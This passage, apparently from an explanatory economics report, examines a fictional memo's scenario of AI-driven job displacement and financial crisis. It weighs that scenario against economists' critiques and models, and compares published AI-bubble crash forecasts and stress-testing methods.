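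Private-credit managers in the story reassure investors that software makes up only 7% to 13% of their assets and that they have "permanent capital", which investors can't suddenly withdraw. But much of this capital comes from life insurers that the managers own. In real life, too, Apollo owns Athene, KKR owns Global Atlantic and Brookfield owns American Equity. These insurers sell annuities, which pay people an income in retirement, and invest some of the money in loans that their owners have arranged.

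In November 2027, regulators move to make insurers hold more capital against private credit. For example, if the requirement rises from 5% to 15%, an insurer with $15 billion of these loans needs $2.25 billion of capital instead of $750 million, even if every borrower is still paying. It has to raise money or sell loans while other insurers are trying to do the same. Some insurers have passed their risks to related companies in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, so nobody can quickly work out who will bear the losses. Moody's warns that it might downgrade Athene, Apollo's shares fall 22% in two days, and markets crash.

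This part of the story is worth taking seriously because insurers have thin capital and hold a lot of private credit. But the defaults, the new capital rules and the crash are invented, and the memo doesn't calculate how much insurers would lose.

### Doubts about prime mortgages

By June 2028, the biggest worry in the fictional memo is home loans. Its figure of $13 trillion for US mortgage debt is accurate. Americans owed $13.17 trillion at the end of 2025, according to the New York Fed's *Household Debt Balances Grow Modestly; Early Delinquencies Level Out for Non-Housing Debts* (2026). The worry is about "prime" borrowers, whom lenders consider very safe. They made 20% down payments, documented their incomes and have credit scores of at least 780 out of 850.

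In the memo, mortgages are sound when lenders make them and become risky later, when the borrowers' incomes fall, whereas many borrowers in the American mortgage crisis of 2007–09 could never have afforded their loans. A household that earns $180,000 a year and pays $48,000 on its mortgage spends 27% of its income on it. If its income halves, that share rises to 53%. Many such households keep paying for a while by using their savings, retirement accounts and credit cards.

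Home prices are down 11% over the past year in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle and 8% in Austin, but the country doesn't yet have a full mortgage crisis. Someone who bought a $1 million home in San Francisco a year earlier with a 20% down payment owes about $800,000 on a home now worth $890,000, so if they can't pay, they can still sell it and repay the loan. CitriniResearch suggests that the mortgage market could crack in the second half of 2028. The S&P 500's drawdown might then approach the 57% of the 2007–09 crisis, which would take the index to about 3,500.

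There was little sign of this in early 2026. The New York Fed found that late mortgage payments were near their normal level but rising. The increase was concentrated in lower-income areas and places where home prices were falling, not among highly paid professionals in general.

The software companies, loans and mortgages in the story all prove overvalued because they were priced as if human expertise would stay scarce. The memo calls the extra pay and asset values that depend on this scarcity the "intelligence premium".

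### The imagined policies

The Federal Reserve can cut interest rates and buy bad loans, but neither gives employers a reason to rehire people whom AI can replace cheaply. The government relies heavily on taxes on wages, so it collects less just as more people need help. In early 2028, federal revenue is 12% below official projections.

Politicians discuss two proposals in the story:

- **The Transition Economy Act** would make payments to displaced workers. The government would fund them by borrowing and by taxing the computing power that companies use to run AI models.
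- **The Shared AI Prosperity Act** would give the public a share of the returns from AI infrastructure and pay it out to households as dividends.

Neither has become law by June 2028. Some politicians on the right call the payments Marxism and warn that a tax on computing would help China, while some on the left fear that AI companies will shape the tax to suit themselves.

A tax on computing could hardly replace the lost revenue if AI were as cheap as the memo assumes. A single person earning $180,000 pays more than $50,000 a year in federal income and payroll taxes, including the employer's share. An AI agent that does the same work costs $2,400 a year, so the tax rate would have to exceed 2,000% to raise as much. Taxing profits would work better. If the employer kept the whole $177,600 saving as profit, the existing 21% federal tax on company profits could bring in about $37,000. The Shared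 AI Prosperity Act is closer to a tax on profits, but a claim on AI infrastructure would miss savings that go to other companies.

Shah supports something similar in real life. Two days after the memo appeared, he called for taxes on windfall gains from AI, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026). His companion essays propose higher taxes on companies, including a "displacement tax" that rises as they replace workers, and a national fund that pays every American a dividend. In *The Compact Is the Cage*, the blogger annode objects that companies would move abroad and that small firms would struggle most with the taxes. Shah accepts that his plan needs closer tax cooperation between countries, annode says.

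The memo ends by returning to February 2026, when American share prices are near record highs and the feedback loops haven't started. CitriniResearch is certain that some of the events it describes won't happen. It is equally certain of the scenario's central assumption, which is that AI will keep improving and the premium on human intelligence will shrink.

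## Would mass displacement of workers really sink the economy?

Mass layoffs reduce total spending only if the people who receive the workers' former pay spend less of it than the workers did. In CitriniResearch's example, a company's workers lose $30 million a year. AI suppliers get $15 million of that, and the company keeps the other $15 million as profit or passes it on to customers as lower prices.

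Suppose $30 million in income shifts from workers who spent 90% of it to recipients who spend 40%. These rates are illustrative, and the calculation ignores taxes. The workers cut their spending by $27 million and the recipients add $12 million, so spending first falls by $15 million. Shops and restaurants then have less to pay their own staff. If every dollar of lost income leads someone to spend 50 cents less, the total fall in spending eventually reaches $30 million.

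The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. This table changes one at a time:

| Change to the example | First fall in spending |
|---|---|
| No change | $15 million |
| Workers had spent only 70% of their pay | $9 million |
| Workers find new jobs at a quarter of their old pay | $8.3 million |
| The company passes its $15 million on through lower prices, and customers spend 90% of what they save | $7.5 million |
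| AI suppliers spend their whole $15 million on new data centres | $6 million |
| Workers find new jobs at half their old pay | $1.5 million |

The price-cut row measures spending at the old prices. The rows about new jobs assume that the workers don't take work or pay from anyone else, but in the memo, displaced professionals push down existing drivers' earnings.

People who take the scenario seriously often point out that high earners do so much of the spending. Spending does fall more when a high earner loses a job, but it falls less for each dollar of lost wages. If a manager who earns $180,000 and spends 70% of it loses that salary, spending falls by $126,000. For a driver who earns $45,000 and spends 95% of it, the drop is about $43,000. But if four drivers lost the same $180,000 between them, spending would fall by $171,000. Even according to the memo, people on lower incomes spend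 more of each extra dollar.

In the memo's scenario, American workers lose about $3 trillion a year across the whole economy. At spending rates of 90% and 40%, spending would initially fall by $1.5 trillion, or 5% of output, which is more than the total fall in output in the 2007–09 recession. The eventual effect on the economy depends on whether investment, exports, lower prices, interest-rate cuts or government payments would fill the gap.

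### What "Ghost GDP" can mean

Every dollar that someone spends on newly produced goods and services is also income for someone else. Economists write this as:

Y = C + I + G + NX

Y is output, or GDP. C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government purchases, and NX is exports minus imports. The equation is true by definition. For example, if a factory makes $1 million of shoes and can't sell them, statisticians count them as investment in inventory.

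"Ghost GDP" therefore can't mean output that has no spending to match it. Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, uses this point in *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) to argue that a scenario in which measured output rises while total demand collapses "violates accounting identities". He is correct, but the memo's scenario mostly avoids the contradiction because GDP eventually falls too. The equation guarantees that output and spending will match, but it doesn't determine whether people will buy everything the economy could produce or whether companies will produce less.

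The phrase makes more sense as a description of who receives the income. If an AI supplier spends $15 million on American-made equipment, GDP includes the full amount, but restaurants near the office that laid off its staff receive none of it. Productivity can also keep rising in a recession. If output falls by 5% and hours worked fall by 15%, output per hour rises by almost 12%.

In *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom AND an Economic and Market Crash?* (2026), Sonu Varghese, chief macro strategist at the American wealth-management firm Carson Group, points out other contradictions in the memo. The memo combines GDP growth of 5% to 10% a year, before adjusting for inflation, with falling prices and collapsing wages. Company profits make up less than a tenth of national income, so if total income grew by 8% and every other kind of income stayed flat, profits would have to rise by more than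 80%. It would be odd for share prices to crash at the same time.

The memo's timeline partly answers this objection too, since the fast growth comes before the market peak of October 2026, but a version of the problem remains. If output falls by 5% and labour's share drops from 56% to 46%, as in the memo, the income that goes to everyone except workers rises from $44 to about $51 for every $100 of original output. Some of that is rent, interest and depreciation rather than profit, but owners as a group would still receive more than before. A 38% fall in share prices would then have to come from fear about the future, a higher discount rate or a sharp split between winning and losing companies.

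### Would the winners invest the money?

In the $30 million example, workers used to save $3 million of the money, while its new recipients save $18 million. The extra $15 million saved equals the gap in spending. If companies use that money to put up buildings or buy machines, total spending doesn't have to fall. Citadel Securities accepts that owners spend less of each dollar than workers do, but points out that they can also reinvest their profits, pay them out as dividends or pay tax on them.

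Carson Group is less confident about investment. Varghese asks why owners would buy more machines when so many potential customers have no income, and how hyperscalers would pay for their data centres. Alphabet and Meta get most of their revenue from advertising, and companies would advertise less if people couldn't afford their products. In the memo, the private-credit market has also seized up.

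In the memo's own example, if American wages fell by $3 trillion and half of the money went to AI suppliers, the suppliers would collect an extra $1.5 trillion a year before running costs. That could pay for the $600 billion to $800 billion a year that the memo's hyperscalers spend. But four real hyperscalers planned to spend about that much in 2026. Investment at that level would not be growing, so it would do almost nothing to replace the workers' lost spending. The memo therefore describes an AI industry with enormous new revenue and hardly any increase in investment. If the industry invested more of that revenue, the slump would be milder.

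Exports could help a single country. American companies with lower costs might sell more services abroad, although some of the money they spend on AI would leave the country to pay for Taiwanese chips. But the world as a whole has nobody to export to, so exports can't make up for lost consumer spending if workers are being displaced everywhere.

### Lower prices and new wants

The economist Paul Krugman thinks the memo leaves out the people who gain. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, he writes that large productivity gains would reduce prices and raise real incomes elsewhere in the economy, and the people who benefit would spend more. He gives the example of video rental shops, which streaming wiped out within a few years without causing a recession. The technology boom of the 1990s did lead to a recession, but only when it ended.

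Carson Group applies the same reasoning to food delivery. If DoorDash charges less, a customer can spend the savings on more egg rolls, which someone at the restaurant has to make. The argument is strong against the memo's scenario of shopping agents eliminating middlemen's fees, because customers keep that money, but it is weaker when companies replace staff and keep the savings as profit.

Varghese considers that unlikely, because real wages grew quickly during earlier productivity booms, such as the one from 1996 to 2004. But by his own figures, productivity grew by more than 2% in the first three quarters of 2025, and almost all of the gain went to profit margins. Lichtenberg reported that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised another possible precedent in the debate, the "Engels' pause" of the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when British output per person rose while wages stagnated.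 The pause shows that workers can miss out on the gains from a technological revolution for a long time, but it is a poor precedent for a collapse in demand because output kept growing.

Optimists also expect people to find new things to want. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would work only 15 hours a week by the early 21st century. Citadel Securities notes that he was right about productivity, but people chose to consume far more instead of working far less. CitriniResearch replies that the new industries of the past needed human workers, whereas AI keeps getting better at the jobs displaced workers would move into.

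That reply is a stronger warning about jobs than about output. If the owners of AI companies spent their profits on holidays at automated resorts, GDP could grow while millions of people stayed unemployed. So the optimists could be right that total spending will hold up, but that would be little comfort to displaced workers.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulated a job market in which AI systems compete with people for the same openings. In the simulation, AI added 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when cheaper products brought in few extra sales, and almost nothing when they brought in many. AI did about a third of the work in both cases. A lawyer who halves the price of a will may not sell many more, because most people need only one, but a software developer who halves the price of a custom program might sell three times as many. Adding 7.2 points to the 4.3% unemployment rate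 of early 2026 would bring it to 11.5%, above the 10.2% in the memo.

### Debts that don't shrink with prices

Krugman allows one exception, that AI could cause a recession if the people and companies that lose from it have so much debt that they must cut their spending far more than the winners increase theirs. He sees "no evidence for that".

Defenders of the memo can point to mortgages, whose payments are fixed in dollars and don't fall when other prices do. If a household's income halves to $90,000 and $48,000 of that goes on its mortgage, it has $42,000 left for taxes and everything else. If other prices then fall by 10%, that $42,000 buys only as much as about $46,700 did before.

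Krugman is probably right about most households, because many of the memo's borrowers could sell their homes for more than they owe. His exception fits heavily indebted software companies much better, and "no evidence" is too strong a claim about them. But their debts are a better explanation for losses at private-credit funds than for a fall in spending across the economy.

### Speed and the price of computing

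If 10 million people lose their jobs over twenty years, that is 500,000 a year, far fewer than the number who retire, but if it happens in two years, employers would have to create jobs at an extraordinary rate to keep up. The memo's scenario depends on the faster losses, which Citadel Securities doubts are realistic. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, with adoption starting slowly, speeding up as costs fall, and levelling off once the most suitable users have the technology. Even if AI can improve itself quickly, it won't necessarily spread through companies as fast, because managers still have to reorganise work, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

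Some economic models produce displacement about as fast as the memo's. In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond working paper, Wang and Wong (2026) estimate that AI could triple productivity and reduce employment by 23%, with half of the loss in the first five years, or a little over 2% of jobs a year. In the memo, roughly 10 million more people, about 6% of those who had jobs, are unemployed after less than two and a half years. The same model also has an outcome in which AI keeps improving and employment rises, so the similar pace doesn't make the memo's scenario likely.

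Citadel Securities also pointed out in February 2026 that there was little sign of AI in the labour data. Most studies since then have found no clear fall in employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Workers say that AI saves them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, but *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) found that the main studies it re-examined were too imprecise to rule out that employers had turned all of that saved time into lower employment. The absence of clear job losses is mildly reassuring about the past, but it is weak evidence of what will happen when people use AI much more.

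The price of computing could slow displacement. Replacing white-collar workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than companies use now. Citadel Securities expects the extra demand to push up the price until people are cheaper than AI for some tasks. Flight (2026) added in *The Economics of Intelligence* that the computing a task needs grows with the square of its complexity. If so, a task twice as complex needs four times as much.

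By raising the price of AI, scarce computing power would protect many workers in one of the memo's examples but hardly any in another. In the first, a typical company saves $30 million in wages by buying $15 million more of AI. If the price of AI doubled, the company would pay $110 million in total whether it automated ($70 million for staff and $40 million for AI) or not ($100 million and $10 million), so it would have no reason to lay anyone off. In the second, an AI agent replaces a product manager, and the agent's price would have to rise 75-fold before she was cheaper.

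This brake is also likely to weaken, because companies are building data centres as fast as they can and the price of using a model has fallen steeply since 2022. If they build too many, the glut would hurt AI investors, as in the overpayment scenario, and make it cheaper to replace workers. The two kinds of crash could therefore reinforce each other.

Varghese thinks the most likely sequence is a bust in AI investment followed by job losses. Companies would cut staff in the recession, as they usually do, and then use AI instead of hiring people back.

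### What central banks could do

Interest-rate cuts could still prevent a slump if they led someone else to spend more, even though they wouldn't get the memo's product manager her old job back. Cheaper loans might persuade a family to build a house or a hospital to add a wing.

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, show how much the central bank's response could matter. In their model, workers spend everything they earn and owners of capital save much of their income. AI lets companies automate more tasks, and capital's share of income rises gradually from 40% to 43%. The outcome depends on policy:

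- If the central bank keeps the interest rate unchanged after inflation, owners don't spend enough to replace the workers' lost consumption. Companies sell less and invest less than they otherwise would. Output ends up about 7% lower.
- If the central bank does whatever it takes to keep everyone employed, companies invest to take advantage of the new technology. Output ends up 10% higher.

The technology is the same in both cases. Fornaro and Wolf chose the numbers for illustration and don't predict a slump, but they identify two reasons a central bank might fail to prevent one. In the early years, automation reduces the demand for workers, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so the central bank must tolerate some inflation to bring real wages down. Later, weak spending by workers might require an interest rate below zero, which central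 banks can't easily set.

Central banks that were already raising rates in the autumn of 2026 might therefore be slow to respond to white-collar layoffs. Fornaro and Wolf suggest that governments help by subsidising employment or cutting taxes on wages. This makes workers cheaper to employ and gives them more money to spend.

### What governments could pay for

Transfers to displaced workers would close the gap more directly. If the government borrowed the money and recipients spent 90% of it, replacing $1.5 trillion of spending would take about $1.7 trillion a year, or 5.6% of output. That is a large sum, but the memo itself notes that the United States ran deficits of around 15% of output during the pandemic.

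Borrowing on that scale is harder to justify if the displacement is permanent. Taxing the winners would avoid the debt but require larger payments. Moving a dollar from someone who would spend 40 cents of it to someone who would spend 90 adds only 50 cents of spending, so the government would have to move the whole $3 trillion. The payments could be smaller if investment or lower prices had already filled part of the gap.

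Defenders of the memo doubt that politicians would act in time, and in the memo, Congress is still arguing in June 2028. Carson Group thinks voters wouldn't tolerate this for long. Varghese describes China as a mild version of the scenario, with fast technical progress, cautious consumers, youth unemployment of about 17% and a weak safety net. He argues that a democracy would respond more forcefully. That may be true eventually, but elections are years apart, and the crisis in the memo unfolds within two years.

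Some government support would start without new legislation, because unemployed people can claim existing benefits and people who earn less pay less tax. Federal revenue is more than $5 trillion a year, so the memo's 12% shortfall would be at least $600 billion a year. That shortfall would also support demand if the government kept spending, although the memo treats it as part of the crisis.

### Why companies might automate too much

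*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why executives might go ahead with layoffs even if those layoffs threatened every company's sales. Suppose seven companies compete in an industry, and each can replace a $100 worker with $80 of AI, saving $20. The worker then spends $35 less on the industry's products, but that loss is spread across all seven companies, so the company that replaced the worker loses only $5 and gains $15 overall. If every company does the same, each saves $20 but loses $35 for every worker it replaces, and they all end up worse off.

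In its simplest form, the model has this result when replacing a worker saves less than the industry's total loss of sales but more than one company's share of that loss. So the harm to companies is greatest when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. At the memo's prices, AI would cost about $1 instead of $80, and companies would save $99 for each $35 of lost sales, so their combined profits would rise. They could still automate more than would be best for them as a group, because each further worker is harder and more expensive to replace, but the trap would be much less severe.

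The model is also limited as evidence for a recession because weak demand in it reduces prices and profits but never output. Each company produces the same amount whether it employs people or AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas first assume that owners spend nothing in the industry. When they relax this assumption, the problem disappears if owners spend enough of their savings. With a saving of $99 and a loss of $35, spending a little over a third of the saving would be enough.

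They conclude that only a tax on automation would fully correct companies' incentives. A universal basic income would not discourage layoffs, but it would give people money to spend, so it could prevent a slump without slowing automation.

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes a trap that depends on expectations. Imagine a law firm that keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after AI fees if it employs a full team, and 70 cents if it automates. Automating would save $400,000 in salaries. With sales of $2.5 million, the team brings in an extra $500,000, so the firm keeps it. If layoffs elsewhere in the city reduce the firm's sales to $1.5 million, the team brings in only an extra $300,000, and the firm lets it go. Its former employees then spend less at other local businesses, which face the same choice. The city could end up with firms keeping their teams or with firms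 automating, and every firm would earn more if they all kept their teams.

This trap arises only if AI fees leave the local economy and salaries are a fixed cost that firms pay even when business is slow. It therefore fits a city, or a country that buys its AI from abroad, better than the United States, where many of the suppliers are based.

### How far labour's share would have to fall

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas models the whole economy to find out when cheaper goods would fail to make up for lost wages. In the model, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income and owners spend 20 cents. Households also do some spending that doesn't depend on their income, and this spending starts at 38. Total output equals this spending divided by the share of extra income that people don't spend.

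When workers receive 60% of income, people spend an average of 62% of any extra income. With basic spending of 38, output is 38 / (1 − 0.62), or 100. Imas then cuts labour's share to 5%, which lowers the portion of extra income people spend to 23.5%. Prices fall by 30%, but basic spending rises only to about 40 because most people already have enough of most things. Output drops to 40 / (1 − 0.235), or roughly 52.

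Imas thinks a contraction is unlikely, partly because labour's share would have to fall a long way. His numbers don't support that reason. If basic spending rises only to 40, output falls below 100 once labour's share drops below about 57%. At 50%, a ten-point fall like the one in the memo, output would be 89, and basic spending would have to rise to 45 to keep output at 100.

His better reasons are that people may find new things to buy, governments may step in, and the simple model leaves out investment. When he adds investment, the slump still happens only if interest rates can't fall far enough to make companies invest what owners save. Once labour's share of income falls to 5%, companies would have to invest more than half of the economy's output to match those savings, up from 15%.

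*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) reaches a similarly mixed result. In its model, automation reduces consumption when many workers are exposed to it, retraining goes badly and a few people own most of the capital. It raises consumption when productivity gains are larger and ownership is broader. Bayraktar places the current American economy near the boundary between these two outcomes.

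### The premises that carry the conclusion

Citadel Securities lists five conditions for a lasting slump: much faster adoption, almost total replacement of labour, no fiscal response, very little new investment and unlimited growth in computing power. These are too demanding, because in Fornaro and Wolf's model a shift of three percentage points in income is enough to cause such a slump if the central bank doesn't respond. AI would only have to replace several million people rather than almost everyone, with computing power growing fast enough to make that possible.

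The memo's slump requires three things to happen at once. Displaced workers must lose income faster than they can find comparable work. The winners must save most of what they gain instead of investing it or passing it on through lower prices. Central banks and governments must also leave the resulting gap in spending open for a year or more. Rapid displacement is the easiest of these to defend if AI keeps improving, though it remains unproven. The assumption about the winners is doubtful because an AI industry with trillions of dollars in new revenue would have strong reasons to invest it.

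The assumption about policy is weak over five years but fairly plausible over one, especially if inflation is high when the layoffs begin. Debt matters most during that first year, because a relief package that Congress passes in December doesn't help a software company that can't refinance its loan in March.

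## How large a crash do other scenarios describe?

Most published scenarios for an AI crash are overpayment scenarios, in which investors decide that AI will earn too little, share prices drop and companies stop building data centres. In the scenarios that give a figure, American share prices fall by 30% to more than 50%. These scenarios differ less about the economy, and most involve a mild recession or none.

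### How far share prices fall

Dario Perkins of TS Lombard published the most detailed of these scenarios in October 2026. He expects the boom to end in early 2028. In his scenario, technology shares then fall 40%, other American shares fall about 20%, and the S&P 500 falls 30%. Shareholders lose about $20 trillion. The percentages are roughly consistent, because technology makes up about 40% of the market's value. A 40% fall in technology shares would therefore lower the market by 16%, and a 20% fall in everything else would lower it by another 12%, for a total of 28%.

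One reason to expect a smaller fall than in the dot-com crash is that prices are lower relative to profits. Perkins puts American technology shares at about 30 times earnings, compared with 70 to 75 times at the dot-com peak.

In S&P Global's December 2025 scenario, the S&P 500 loses more than half its value. The largest AI companies couldn't cause this alone. Seven companies made up nearly 30% of the index, and even if they lost 80% of their value, the others would have to fall by about 37% for the index to halve. S&P Global assumes that AI companies drive the value of the whole market, so a sharp sell-off spreads to other shares. Donovan expects a sell-off to spread less than in earlier bubbles because the AI boom has been so narrow.

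Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and formerly the IMF's second most senior official, estimated in The Economist in October 2025 that a market fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. The foreign loss would equal about 20% of a year's output in the rest of the world, compared with less than 10% in the dot-com crash. Her estimate measures how much people now have at stake, without specifying when a crash might happen or what would trigger it.

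Some analysts expect a large fall rather than just exploring one. Ma (2026), in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*, reported that the research firm Capital Economics expects the S&P 500 to be 17% below its October 2026 peak by the end of 2027. The firm also expects AI investment to fall in 2028 and reduce economic growth. According to 中财网's *策略师预计AI泡沫未来两年将破裂 标普500指数料现2008年来最严重大跌* (2026), Joachim Klement, a strategist at the London investment bank Panmure Liberum, expects the index to end 2027 at 5,000, 36% below its level in early October. That is close to the 38% drawdown in CitriniResearch's memo, although Klement attributes the crash to the end of enthusiasm for AI shares. The S&P 500 first closed above 5,000 in February 2024, so the fall he forecasts would undo less than three years of gains.

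### What sets off the crash

Perkins lists six possible triggers and thinks any one of them could be enough:

- **Revenue falls short.** Studies he cites suggest that the AI industry needs $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion a year by 2030, about 14 times its current revenue.
- **Credit becomes scarce.** AI companies may need to sell about $700 billion of new bonds in 2027, including $400 billion from hyperscalers.
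- **Depreciation rises** as new data centres open.
- **AI laboratories sell shares to the public** and have to reveal more about their finances.
- **The chip shortage turns into a glut** because customers ordered more than they needed.
- **Regulation tightens** after a security incident or a political backlash.

The list makes a crash look more certain than it is, because several of its items would happen together. If AI revenue disappointed, lenders would become more cautious and chip orders would fall, so one piece of bad news could account for half the list. A security incident is a more independent risk, since it could happen while revenue was growing quickly. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, IMF head Georgieva (2026) also warns that incidents involving advanced models or cyberattacks could damage confidence, and that a major attack on payments or trading would cause immediate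 losses as well.

Strong productivity growth wouldn't rule out a crash. The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* described an overpayment scenario in which investors might lower their expectations of AI profits because of stronger competition. It warned that this could cause an abrupt market correction "even if productivity gains are realized".

### Lost output and lost jobs

Perkins estimates that the end of the boom would lower American output by about 2%. He expects technology investment as a share of output to be about three percentage points higher by early 2028 than in 2023, and he assumes the whole increase then disappears. Output would fall by less than three points because much of the equipment is imported. If an American company cancels a $10 billion order for Taiwanese chips, American investment and imports both fall by $10 billion, and American output barely changes.

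Losing output doesn't always mean a recession. The IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). At that rate, it could lose 2% of its output gradually over a year and still grow by 0.3%. If it lost the same 2% in six months, it would shrink by almost 1% over that half-year.

This helps to explain how the United States loses more than 2.5 million jobs in S&P Global's scenario but avoids a recession. The result is still surprising, because the scenario includes a halving of share prices, defaults by technology companies and a sharp cut in bank lending. In 2001, the economy had a mild recession even though no major bank failed. Other parts of the economy would have to grow quite strongly to offset the damage in S&P Global's scenario.

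S&P Global's headline puts the 2.5 million lost jobs in the technology sector, but the article places them "in the tech sector and beyond", so they could include restaurant staff whose customers had lost their jobs. Perkins counts only jobs that depend on building data centres, which he estimates at about 500,000 now and 800,000 by the end of 2027. If all of these disappeared, the unemployment rate would rise by about half a percentage point, not counting the effects of any wider loss of business confidence. S&P Global's figure is about three times Perkins's estimate for 2027, partly because the two cover different workers.

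Fear of unemployment could add to the damage by making people save more. In CitriniResearch's memo, this is an important reason spending falls. Donovan expects it to matter much less in an AI bust, because few people outside the technology sector would know anyone whose job was at risk.

### Losses for lenders

Perkins expects lenders to lose $125 billion to $190 billion, less than a hundredth of what shareholders lose. The calculation has four steps:

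1. AI-related debt comes to about $2.9 trillion.
2. About 25% of it is at risk, or $725 billion.
3. Borrowers default on 35% of that between 2028 and 2030, or about $254 billion.
4. Lenders recover 25% to 50% of the defaulted debt, so they lose about $127 billion to $190 billion.

The 25% in the second step may be too low. Perkins expects AI companies other than the hyperscalers to owe about $2.1 trillion by the end of 2027, made up of $545 billion in bonds, $920 billion in bank loans and $650 billion in private credit. If all of this debt were at risk, the same default and recovery rates would mean losses of about $370 billion to $555 billion.

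Large American banks could probably survive even that. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test, they lost more than $550 billion in a hypothetical recession with 10% unemployment and share prices down by half, and all of them stayed above the minimum capital requirement. Banks would also bear less than half of the losses in the larger calculation, because bondholders and private-credit funds made the other loans. But Perkins's calculation covers only defaults, and leaves out the losses of investors who have to sell sound bonds at low prices because they need cash.

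### How long the damage lasts

Perkins compares the recession in his scenario with those of 1990 and 2001, both mild by historical standards. In Schroders' bust scenario, investment falls for two years, as it did after the dot-com crash. Lower interest rates and some government support then help consumers lead a recovery from late 2028. Donovan expects American growth to dip at first while AI investment falls, but thinks other investment will hold up better.

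S&P Global is more pessimistic about the long run. In its scenario, companies cut spending on innovation, which reduces investment and the economy's potential growth.

The table also includes a crash scenario from the IMF's October 2026 forecasts, as reported in 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026).

| Scenario | Trigger | Fall in American shares | Lost output | Jobs | Credit losses | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
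| TS Lombard | Any of six, including weak revenue | 30%; technology 40% | US output about 2% lower | 800,000 lost | $125–190 billion | Similar to 1990 or 2001 |
| Schroders, "AI Bust" | Doubts about returns on AI spending | No figure | Mild US recession | Unemployment rises | No figure | From late 2028 |
| S&P Global | Sell-off of leading AI shares | More than 50% | No US recession | More than 2.5 million lost | Technology companies default | Lasting damage to growth |
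| Donovan | A bubble bursts | No figure | US growth dips | Losses mostly in technology | Some small banks at risk | Other shares start to recover within six months |
| Gopinath | None; assumes a fall like the dot-com crash | Similar to the dot-com crash | US growth about 2 points lower | No figure | No figure | No date |
| 凤凰网, on the IMF | AI or its profits disappoint | Steep fall | World growth up to 1.3 points lower in 2028 | No figure | No figure | No date |

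### What the authors sell

TS Lombard sells research to investors, and Perkins's report includes portfolio advice. S&P Global's scenario comes from the division that sells data and analysis, which is separate from its credit-rating business. Both have a reason to make a crash sound worth studying. Capital Economics also sells research, and Panmure Liberum earns money when its clients trade and companies raise funds.

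Schroders and UBS, where Donovan works, manage other people's money and benefit when clients stay invested. Their scenarios are fairly reassuring, with a short recession followed by a recovery. Schroders expects the recovery to include a wider range of companies and new market leaders, which would suit a firm that charges clients for choosing shares.

Gopinath and the IMF have no investment product to sell, but the IMF would probably face more criticism for missing a crisis than for warning about one that never happened. These interests push the authors toward different conclusions, but they don't make any of the estimates wrong. Perkins's credit estimate is easier to trust than most because readers can change its assumptions and see how the result changes.

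### How official bodies get from a story to numbers

A central bank can use four main steps to test how an AI crash would affect a lender. Suppose that lender has $100 billion of loans and $12 billion of capital.

1. **Choose a shock.** Investors decide that AI companies will earn half the profits they had expected.
2. **Set paths for markets and the economy.** Share prices fall 40% within a year, companies have to pay two percentage points more to borrow, and output falls by 2%.
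3. **Run the paths through a model.** Using past recessions as a guide, the model estimates that 6% of the bank's borrowers will default instead of the usual 1%.
4. **Calculate losses and remaining capital.** The bank recovers half of the defaulted loans and loses $3 billion. It loses another $2 billion on bonds and trading but earns $1 billion from its ordinary business. Its capital falls to $8 billion, or 8% of its original loans.

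If regulators require 7%, the bank passes. If the central bank had instead assumed that 10% of borrowers default, the loan losses would be $5 billion, capital would fall to 6%, and the bank would fail. Real tests are more detailed and require more capital for riskier loans, but their results depend just as much on the assumptions.

The IMF ran a simple test of this kind in April 2026 on government debt in emerging markets. It assumed government bonds and loans lost 40% of their value. In countries with the weakest credit ratings, government debt makes up about 20% of banks' assets, so a typical loss would be around 8% of their total assets. In nearly half of the countries with low ratings or none, the banking system would have less than 10% capital and need new money.

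The same method works for AI equipment. If a new generation of chips made older equipment so uncompetitive that its owners had to write off 40% of its value, a hyperscaler with $300 billion of equipment and $500 billion of shareholders' equity would lose $120 billion. It would still have $380 billion of equity, so its lenders would be fairly safe. A neocloud with $30 billion of equipment and $6 billion of equity would lose $12 billion and become insolvent.

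The write-off doesn't cost the hyperscaler any cash, but the company may have to spend heavily on replacement chips to keep its customers. A useful test would therefore include the cost of replacing equipment as well as its lost value.

### The IMF's October scenarios

In October 2026 the IMF described three possible outcomes of the AI boom without ranking them by likelihood, 凤凰网 reported. In the most favourable, AI raises productivity widely and the world economy grows strongly with low inflation. In another, AI also works as hoped, but chipmakers and other suppliers can't keep up with demand. Inflation and interest rates rise, and growth is slower for a while before the productivity gains arrive.

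The crash happens if AI disappoints, or if AI companies earn much less than investors expected. Investment falls in the United States, Asian countries export less, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. Asia is vulnerable because it supplies so much of the equipment. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier.

News reports give two figures for the damage. According to 凤凰网, world growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower. Post Today's *IMF เตือนหุ้น AI ร่วงหนัก* (2026) puts world output in 2028 at 1.1% below the IMF's projection. Both could be right, because one measures growth and the other measures the level of output. If output were 0.2% above the projection in 2027 and growth were then 1.3 points lower in 2028, output would be about 1.1% below the projection. For the United States, 董 reports that the IMF's estimate is almost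 the same as Perkins's 2%.

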